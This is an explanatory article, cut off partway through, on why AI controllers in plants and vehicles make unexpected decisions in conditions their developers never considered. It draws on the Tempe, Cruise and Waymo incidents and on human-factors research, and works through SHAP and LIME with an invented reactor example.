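# Explaining and predicting unexpected AI decisions in safety-critical industry

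## How AI is used in industrial control, and what it means to explain or predict it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in industrial control is software that engineers train on data, rather than program rule by rule, to help run plants, vehicles and infrastructure. In refineries and chemical works, it forecasts alarms, recommends settings to operators and, at a few sites, adjusts the valves directly. Sometimes it does something the operators did not expect, which researchers who study pilots and plant operators call an automation surprise. In a process that can burn or explode, it can injure people before anyone has worked out the cause.

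Engineers, regulators and researchers disagree about how to deal with unexpected AI decisions. Some want operators to receive the reasons with each decision. Others would allow only models simple enough for a person to read in full. Still others care less about reasons than about predicting what a system will do and keeping it within limits. The disagreement matters most when a system runs in conditions its developers did not anticipate, because neither their tests nor the operators' experience with the system covers those conditions.

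### Control, alarms and safety functions

Sensors in a process plant measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Controllers compare each measurement with a target and adjust a valve, pump or heater to close the gap. The most common kind, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, calculates the adjustment from the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and the rate at which the gap is changing. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to coordinate several valves. A distributed control system (DCS) links this equipment and displays its data in a control room. Engineers call such equipment operational technology. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies of several countries issued joint guidance on using AI in operational technology.

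The operator supervises the process while it runs and can intervene. Operators may have several hundred signals to watch, so they depend on alarms, but the alarms can also become a burden. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports that the refinery made this cut with new operations management software. A reduction that large suggests that most of the earlier alarms gave operators little useful information. Operators have to read any explanation from an AI system on the same screens, while also watching the signals and alarms.

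A safety function has the narrower job of bringing the process to a safe state or keeping it there. A typical example is an emergency shutdown that cuts off the feed when pressure passes a fixed limit. Designers usually give safety functions their own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in ordinary control does not disable them. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4, according to how often they may fail dangerously. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure on demand between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each further level divides both bounds by ten, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the pressure in a vessel would pass its limit once in ten years, a SIL 2 shutdown that fails on one demand in 200 leaves one unprotected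 event in about 2,000 years.

### Where AI sits among these layers

AI can be added to this arrangement without controlling any equipment. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, an AI assistant built on the existing control system forecasts problems for operators. Its supplier, Honeywell (2025), reported that in a pilot on one unit it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Honeywell did not report how many forecasts were false or how many events the assistant missed, so its accuracy can't be calculated from these results. A 12-minute warning still gives operators time to act if they believe the forecast.

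AI can also recommend a setting and leave a person to enter it. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), most of them at the automation company ABB, expected machine learning to support decisions in most industrial uses, with the human remaining responsible. This describes the industry less completely now than it did then. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, where the software recommends actions and takes some automatically. On 19 November 2026, the Japanese supplier Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

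The longest record of direct control comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had not worked well enough on the column, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the two companies automated this job with a learned model. They trained the model on a simulator, and engineers reviewed its behaviour and had it trained further when they found that behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months, operators checked the model's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The model then began moving the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms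 and interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions) stayed active, and operators could switch the model off.

In early 2022 the model ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It has now been in routine service for more than four years, though the companies installed a revised version in April 2022. ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa has also applied the same algorithm to acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several coordinated AI agents control the process. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa also integrated these agents with the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would cover them.

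### How a learned model gets its behaviour

In conventional safety-critical software, developers write requirements, turn them into code and check the code against them at each stage. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a different cycle for machine learning. Developers train a model on data representative of the problem, measure its performance against criteria they chose beforehand, and refine it until it meets them. No one writes the rule that connects a particular input to a particular output.

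In a simple invented example, a reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries it away. A learned model reads the reactor temperature T and the feed flow F, and sets the opening of the cooling valve to f(T, F), a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers collect records of good operation, each with a temperature, a flow and the valve opening that suited them. A training program then changes the parameters until the outputs of f are close to the recorded openings. All the records come from flows of 40 to 80 cubic metres an hour. In that range the feed reacts about as fast as it arrives, so a lower flow produces less heat, and the fitted function opens the valve less.

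Reinforcement learning, the method used at Yokkaichi, needs no record of correct answers. The algorithm tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards actions that score better. Yokogawa's version finds a control strategy in about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The trials take place in a simulator to avoid experimenting on a live column, so the model learns from the simulator as the cooling valve's model learns from records. A disturbance that the simulator's builders left out has no influence on what the model learns.

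A trained model has no built-in check that stops it from producing an output when an input is unlike its training data. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through simple functions, in several layers. This arithmetic works as well for a flow of 10 as for a flow of 60. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, and if its lowest flow threshold is 45, every smaller flow down to zero takes the same branch. Training keeps errors small where there are records, but elsewhere the output depends on whatever shape the function happens to have. Two models that agree closely between 40 and 80 can therefore give opposite outputs at 10. Control software normally limits a valve command to between 0 and 100%, so a baseless command has the same form as a sound one.

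McDermid and colleagues point out that learned models are valuable because they generalise beyond their training data. An automated car, for example, has to recognise pedestrians in situations that its training set did not contain. But it is hard to know how far a model's generalisation holds. Testing on held-back data is only a limited check, because developers usually draw the test cases from the same records as the training cases. Kotriwala and colleagues mention models that did well on both training and test data because of an unknown bias in the data, then failed in use.

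### Operating domains and unconsidered conditions

Suppose the operators leave the cooling model on during a start-up. Feed enters at only 10 cubic metres an hour, but unreacted material has built up in the vessel and is starting to react. The reactor is at 165 °C and heating up. The cooling valve should be about 70% open, but the model closes it to 20%.

No component failed. The sensors read correctly, and the software computed the function its developers had approved. That function treated low flow as a sign of little heat, even when the flow was too low for this to hold. Its inputs did not include the quantity that mattered, the amount of unreacted material.

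A system's operating domain is the set of conditions for which developers designed, trained and tested it. Standards often use the term "operational design domain", which comes from automated driving. The cooling model's domain is steady production at flows of 40 to 80. Developers deliberately exclude some conditions from a domain, with an instruction or a limit for each. An unconsidered condition is a mode of use or a situation that developers neither designed for nor deliberately excluded, so it has no test results, limits or instructions in the manual. Start-ups were an unconsidered condition for the cooling model. If the developers had thought about them, they might have told operators to switch the model off below a flow of 40, or written software that did so.

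The physics of the start-up is the same in both cases, but somebody made a decision about it in only one of them, and an operator looking at the screen may be unable to tell which. A condition that nobody considered also may not show up as a reading outside its usual range. For example, a new catalyst could make the reaction run hotter at a flow of 60 and an ordinary temperature, and a check on the range of each input would not detect the change.

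Such a gap could realistically occur during start-ups. Kotriwala and colleagues cite work showing that plants run with a high degree of autonomy in stable production, while operators get very little automated support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. Plants also spend most of their time in stable production, so they are likely to have the fewest records of the periods when operators most need help. At the Yokkaichi column, the domain widened with experience. The 35-day trial ran from 17 January to 21 February, so it provided no evidence about summer. Evidence on seasonal swings of about 40 °C came only from the following year of operation.

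### Explanation, transparency and predictability

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. McDermid and colleagues call this a local explanation, as distinct from a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs. For the cooling valve, "it closed to 20% because the flow was only 10" is local, and "it opens the valve less at lower flows" is global. Neither sentence justifies the action. McDermid and colleagues stress that explanation methods can describe a model and provide some information about causes, but the people who chose the data and accepted the results must supply good reasons for having built it that way.

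Transparency is openness about how a whole system was built, how it works and what its limits are. Yokogawa and ENEOS have been fairly transparent about the Yokkaichi column. They have published the algorithm's name, the stages of testing and the safeguards, but these don't explain why a valve moved at a particular time.

Predictability is how well a person or a tool can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. It can exist without explanation, as the same column shows. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff report that the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, so anyone in the control room can say roughly where the level will be an hour from now. The valve movements were harder to predict. During the 35-day trial, operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was doing things with the valves "that they had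 not thought of". They called even though they had already spent six months checking its recommendations, which an ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said had helped them understand and trust the model. Staff say the operators now feel comfortable letting it run. People can still predict only the level, not each valve movement, and only in conditions like those the column has already been through.

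A decision can also be easy to explain but hard to predict. Imagine a pump alarm that uses a small decision tree, which the software rebuilds every night from the latest month of data. Anybody can check the branches and find the complete explanation for an alarm, such as vibration above one threshold and temperature above another. But nobody can say today whether the same readings will raise an alarm tomorrow, because the software hasn't built tomorrow's tree yet. The tree is readable ("interpretable" in the literature), meaning that a person can follow its whole logic, but reading it makes only the current version predictable.

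Whether a decision can be predicted also depends on who is predicting it. The cooling model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so months beforehand an engineer with a copy could have entered 165 °C and a flow of 10 and read off 20%. But nobody had thought to test start-up conditions, and the movement surprised the operator on shift.

### Before deployment, during operation, after an incident

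McDermid and colleagues sort explanations by when people want them and why. Before deployment, engineers and independent assessors have to decide whether a system is fit for use. They mainly need global explanations, which they have weeks to study. In a medical example from the paper, two neural networks predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour, with nearly equal accuracy (86.5% and 87.1%). A feature attribution method, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output, showed that one network gave more weight to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, while the other gave more weight to age and gender. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have missed this difference. Similarly, an assessor who saw that the cooling model closes the valve when flow is low could have asked whether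 low flow always means little heat.

During operation, the explanation is for the operator, who has to accept, correct or override one decision while the process keeps moving. The operator needs a local explanation, and needs it quickly. Kotriwala and colleagues distinguish the time needed to produce an explanation from the time a person needs to understand it, and in 2021 they knew of only one publication on explanation methods that had measured how long understanding takes. The attributions in the ventilator example took one to two minutes to compute on a modest computer. That may be fast enough for a doctor at a bedside, but with a reactor at 165 °C and heating, it could use up much of the time left to open the valve. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations in the moment would be of practical use to drivers of automated cars.

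After an incident, investigators need to know why the system did what it did and whether it would do so again, which calls for both local and global explanations. They have time, but they depend on the plant having recorded the inputs, the outputs and the exact version of the model then running. With these records, they could run the cooling model again, vary the flow and find that the low reading had closed the valve. They would then have to ask the model's developers why the training data covered only steady production and why nobody had decided whether the model should be on during a start-up.

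## Why unexpected decisions are dangerous in conditions nobody considered

During steady running, a surprise from an automated system is usually a nuisance. The operator checks a few readings, perhaps telephones an engineer, and then accepts the action or cancels it. Four premises lead to the conclusion that the same surprise becomes dangerous in an unconsidered condition:

1. No test programme covers every condition that a plant or vehicle will meet.
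2. Outside its operating domain, a learned model goes on producing outputs, often with high confidence.
3. Operators act on a mental picture of the system, and that picture is wrong there too.
4. Without a reason for an action, operators can't tell a fault from a correct but unusual action in the time they have.

If all four premises hold, the people responsible for catching bad decisions are least able to do so where those decisions are most likely. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others, and the fourth needs the most qualification.

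### What testing leaves out

Suppose ten factors can vary in a plant, such as feed quality, outdoor temperature and valve wear, and each has five levels worth testing. That makes 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A simulator that ran one every minute would need more than 18 years to test them all, and the tests would still cover only the factors the engineers thought to vary.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, not from broken parts. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

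| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers confirm acceptable behaviour by testing | Developers redesign the function or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, though nobody has checked | Developers search for these scenarios with simulation, varied tests and road driving |

Each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom row to the top. Nobody expects developers to find every unknown hazardous scenario, so they have to show that the risk from the rest is acceptably low. The same reasoning is a fair objection to the first premise. Engineers have never tested a boiler in every possible condition, and they don't need to if the untested conditions are rare or harmless.

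Developers can also overlook common situations. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

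| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
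| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate from even though she was crossing the road the whole time. It then predicted either no movement or the usual movement for the new class, which for a bicycle in a traffic lane is to continue along the lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

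Uber had restricted its tests by speed, road type and weather. The car was inside this operating domain, on a mapped route and a dry road and within the 45 mph limit. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so a more careful hazard analysis would probably have included this scenario. The NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessment procedures.

Even a condition that people have planned for can surprise them. In March 2019, two driverless trucks at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia lost traction after heavy rain and collided, as Mining.com's *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports. Nobody was hurt. According to a regulator's statement in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, BHP had procedures for restricting speed but had not applied them because the weather changed so suddenly.

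### High confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each output, but the usual formula doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall when the situation is unfamiliar. For example, a hypothetical model reads the vibration v of a pump in millimetres a second and gives the probability of a bearing fault as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2(v − 5). The probability is 50% at v = 5, 88% at v = 6, and above 99.9999% at v = 15. If the training records stop at v = 8, they don't support that last figure, and the reading could come from a loose sensor. The formula measures how far an input lies from the boundary between the two classes, whether or not any training records are nearby. Neural networks draw more complicated boundaries, but they commonly calculate confidence with a similar formula.

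In conditions nobody considered, a wrong output can pass through the rest of a system as if it were correct. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

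The car's software then used the object's last tracked position to determine which side of the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the laser sensors used for tracking had picked up only her raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact. After a side impact, the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but the lane edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the position. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a fault mode that brought it to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

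Exponent found no failed hardware or software, but the software misjudged where the woman was. Exponent ruled out a failure to recognise a person as the reason the car pulled over, because after a collision the software treats every object that isn't a vehicle as a possible person.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent says in its summary that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to a calculation in the same analysis showing that braking when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. But Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have investigated after the impact before driving on.

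Designers can address the second premise by building systems that ask for help when they are uncertain. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these requests early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and they worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

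Waymo (2026) told the regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests from the vehicles rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. During those 11 hours, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for unrelated reasons such as ordinary traffic. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted in a comment that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Waymo's designers had considered dark signals, but apparently not that hundreds of cars might send requests about them at once.

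Asking for help therefore works only when enough people are free to answer and the software detects that something is unusual. The Cruise car's software had assigned the collision to an existing category.

### The operator's mental picture

Psychologists described the operator's side of this problem decades before learned models reached control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can add to its operators' problems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator whatever remains, along with the job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails. She gave several reasons why people do this badly:

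- Even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.
- Knowledge of a process fades without use. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information.
- Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a vessel leaks, for instance, a controller can keep the level on target by opening the feed valve further, until the valve is fully open and the level drops.

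Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking operators to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. She called such checking "an impossible task". She was writing about decisions that somebody had specified in advance, unlike a learned model's.

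The Tempe crash fits her account of attention. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on its second lap of a test route, and the operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's failure to guard against such complacency as a contributing factor. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

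Attentive operators can still misunderstand a system. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a programmed route. They collected pilots' experiences in service, then tested pilots' understanding in an experiment. The pilots generally handled routine tasks well. They had difficulty mainly in unusual situations with little time, when they lost track of which mode was active or did not know how the system's functions affected one another.

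A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. On some airliners, for example, entering "33" on a dial could command a 3.3-degree descent in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in another, which is several times as steep at a normal approach speed. Some systems also change mode without a pilot's command, for instance on reaching a target altitude. Pilots describing such incidents asked what the system was doing, why it had done it and what it would do next.

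Mines have had similar problems with driverless machines. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two haul trucks that stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed. Two operators went to recover them by hand, and the trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless truck and an oncoming water cart. The truck was turning at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, and the water cart's driver did not know the truck's route. NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* lists as a contributing factor that the excavator operator and the dozer operator had not established where all the dozers were. These incidents show how people misjudge automated machines, but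 they aren't evidence of how learned models behave outside their operating domains.

Training should make an operator's understanding of the system more accurate, but six months of practice had not prevented surprises at the Yokkaichi column. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, by hand or on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, however, so she thought training for extreme situations had to teach general strategies. She also expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, because they get the least practice.

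Neither Bainbridge nor Sarter and Woods studied learned models, and Bainbridge's short paper argues from earlier studies rather than reporting an experiment. But the third premise doesn't depend on how the automation works inside. It requires only that people learn to predict a system from the conditions in which they have watched it, which the cockpit research supports well.

### Telling a fault from a correct surprise

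An unexpected action may be right, and an expected one may be wrong.

| | Right in the circumstances | Wrong in the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The operator rightly leaves it alone | The operator leaves it alone, and harm can follow |
| **Unexpected** | The operator may cancel it and cause harm | The operator may cancel it in time |

A learned controller on a gas compressor might detect an early sign of surge, a reversal of flow that can wreck the machine, and respond by opening a recycle valve. The open valve wastes energy by sending gas back to the inlet. Everything on the operator's screen looks normal, so the operator closes the valve, which brings on the surge.

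Whether an operator should override a surprising action depends on the probability p that it is wrong, the harm H from leaving a wrong action in place, and the harm C from cancelling a right one. Overriding is better when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H). If H is nine times C, the operator should override whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%. If H and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. In familiar conditions, operators can estimate p roughly from experience. In a condition nobody considered, their experience is of almost no help, but a reason for the action could help them estimate p. In the reactor example, an operator who knew about the unreacted material and was given the reason "the flow is low" would know that the valve was moving the wrong way.

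Uber's engineers had faced a similar choice when they designed the car's emergency braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. In Tempe the alarm was correct, and the delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. By then, the hardest braking the design allowed could not have prevented the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. Uber later removed that restriction.

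Until then, the car had done nothing surprising. It kept to its lane at about 44 mph, as it would have on an empty road, so its behaviour gave the operator no cue to intervene. An explanation given only after a surprising action would have come too late.

The fourth premise also assumes that the operator has to understand an action before responding to it. Often the operator can put the process into a safe state without that understanding. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She thought manual shutdown could work if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

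But it isn't always obvious which state is safe. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In San Francisco's power cut, the problem was that the waiting Waymo cars were stationary. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and one member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency also rejected the description of such events as "edge cases", because power cuts and earthquakes are to be expected.

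The road crashes happened too fast for any explanation to help. Exponent cites research showing that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an easily identified hazard straight ahead, and the Tempe system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, while the car was already pulling over. The fourth premise is strongest for slower processes that have no easy and safe way to stop, such as running some plants or flying an aircraft.

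### What the records explained afterwards

In Tempe, investigators could reconstruct why the car failed to brake. Uber gave the NTSB data covering about 39 minutes on public roads, including each classification, predicted path and planned action, and replayed the sensor recordings. Cameras showed the road and where the operator was looking. Uber also described the design, including the discarded positions and the one-second delay. The resulting timeline does not explain why the classifier chose "vehicle" at one moment and "unknown object" at the next. Explaining that would require examining the classifier itself.

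To investigate the San Francisco crash, Exponent used Cruise's viewing software to review the car's perception, predictions and planned movements frame by frame. It also read design documents and interviewed engineers. Exponent relied on material from Cruise and could not guarantee that the material was complete.

Cruise took hours to establish even what the car had done. The first videos available to its staff ended before the dragging. At 12:16 a.m., nearly three hours after the crash, they drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped immediately after impact. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., after checking data from the remote assistance centre.

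Waymo says requests rose and answers slowed across its fleet, but it doesn't explain why each car stopped. It says experts would have to manually review whether a particular car really needed help. The company treats its detailed reports on stoppages as confidential, so the city can't study them. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says staff or first responders had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, but the published figures don't include the reason for each.

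The crash investigators learned most from intermediate results that the software had stored under names people understand, such as "bicycle" and "side impact". A model that converts sensor readings directly into a valve opening stores no such record unless its developers add one. Without one, investigators who rerun the model have to work out for themselves what it was responding to.

Much of the public evidence comes from road vehicles because their failures happen in front of witnesses, and because accident investigators and permit authorities can demand data and publish it. An incident inside a plant may lead only to an internal inquiry. The danger also differs in plants, where many processes give operators minutes to respond and independent safety functions back up the ordinary controls. In the Tempe car, a Volvo, Uber had disabled the built-in collision warning and emergency braking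 while its own system was driving, which NTSB said removed a layer of protection. A plant that keeps its safety functions active still has that layer, provided their fixed limits are also right for the condition nobody considered.

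## The case for telling operators why

Some engineers and researchers argue that an AI system should explain each unexpected action to the people in charge of the process. People responsible for safety have to supervise the system, correct its mistakes and learn how it behaves. On this view, they can't do any of that properly if they see only its outputs.

Human-factors research gives some support to the view that operators should be told the reasons for a system's decisions. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied wanted to know both what the flight computer was doing and why it had acted. Bainbridge objected to human checking because an operator could judge only whether a computer's decision looked acceptable. Knowing the reason for the decision would give the operator something more specific to check.

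In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues call explanation "a core operational requirement". They worry that people who accept AI outputs uncritically may do well in familiar situations but struggle in new ones. They also cite the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose seven requirements for trustworthy AI include transparency and human oversight. When they applied explanation methods to pictures of metal parts and recordings of machines, the results pointed to physically meaningful signs of defects and faults. They did not study whether operators trusted or used the explanations.

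*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, argues on behalf of workers that they can take a meaningful part in decisions about their work only if somebody explains those decisions in operational terms. It gives the example of a system that estimates workers' fatigue and shows that chest movement and maximum heart rate matter most to the estimate. A worker or scheduler can't tell from either fact what to change at the workstation.

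False alarms are the most practical concern for plant operators. *ASTRO* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for industrial control systems, argues that operators need to know the reasoning behind an alert to act on it without risking a costly false shutdown. In one confirmed attack, an attribution method traced the alert mainly to the level sensors under attack and the pumps connected to them. An operator with that information knows which instruments to check first.

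A reason can also show where a mistake is. An operator who reads that the cooling valve closed "because the flow is low" can check the flow sensor, but would have no reason to if they saw only the output of 20%. Looking for reasons can also improve the system, as when engineers had the Yokkaichi model trained further. But all these benefits depend on the stated reason being the real one and on the operator getting it in time.

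### Dividing an output among the inputs

According to *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026), the most widely used explanation methods in industrial fault diagnosis are SHAP and LIME, both kinds of feature attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP divides the difference between a model's actual output and a baseline output among the model's inputs, using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

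The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The number of inputs is n, and S stands for each set of inputs that excludes i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from its baseline value to its actual one. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all switching orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The share φᵢ is the average change that input i causes across all orders.

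The invented reactor has only two inputs, so the calculation is short. The baseline is normal running, with a temperature of 150 °C and a flow of 60 cubic metres an hour. During the start-up, the temperature is 165 °C and the flow is 10 cubic metres an hour. An engineer runs the model on all four combinations of baseline and start-up values.

| Temperature | Flow | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (150 °C) | Baseline (60) | 50% |
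| Actual (165 °C) | Baseline (60) | 60% |
| Baseline (150 °C) | Actual (10) | 15% |
| Actual (165 °C) | Actual (10) | 20% |

If the temperature switches first, it opens the valve from 50% to 60%, a change of +10 points. The flow then closes it from 60% to 20%, a change of −40. If the flow switches first, it closes the valve from 50% to 15%, a change of −35, and the temperature then opens it to 20%, a change of +5. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half:

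- Temperature: (10 + 5) / 2 = +7.5 points
- Flow: (−40 − 35) / 2 = −37.5 points

The shares add up to −30, the difference between 50% and 20%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values combine it with two other reasonable properties: a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

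Twenty inputs would give 2^20 combinations, more than a million, so practical versions estimate the shares from a sample. Kernel SHAP does this for any model by fitting a weighted regression to the sampled outputs. Other versions save time by using the internal structure of a neural network or a decision tree.

For the operator, the result means that the low flow closed the valve and the high temperature pushed weakly the other way. This correctly describes the model's arithmetic but leaves out the most important fact, that a flow of 10 is outside the training range of 40 to 80. The calculation would produce the same kind of result for a flow of 45, which is inside that range. It also can't attribute any of the decision to the unreacted material, because that is not an input.

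Two of the four outputs in the calculation also come from a region where the model has no records. This is a general problem with SHAP, because switching inputs one at a time can create combinations that never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the effect on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each data point had 20 features that normally agreed with one another. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest, so a correct explanation had to give those five the largest shares. An outlier detector found every outlier, but the usual Shapley calculation explained about a quarter of them wrongly when the data had little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. The calculation mixed values from different data points, and the detector treated many of the mixtures as outliers.

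Frye and colleagues sharply reduced the errors by filling in the missing inputs only with values that occur alongside the known ones in the data. This method suits familiar conditions, but no record from the reactor has a flow anywhere near 10, so there are no matching temperatures to use.

An explanation also depends on the baseline with which the model's output is compared. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes two common choices, the output for one reference input and the model's average output, and favors the average because a single reference can be arbitrary. But an operator might need a single reference. If they ask, "Why is the valve at 20% when it was at 50% ten minutes ago?", the baseline should be the readings from ten minutes ago, because an average over last year's production wouldn't explain the change since then.

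### Nearby cases and changed inputs

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simpler one. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The program generates many inputs close to the one in question, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the closest inputs the most weight. A penalty keeps the formula short.

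Around the start-up readings, the result for the cooling valve might be

opening ≈ 20 + 0.3 × (T − 165) + 0.8 × (F − 10)

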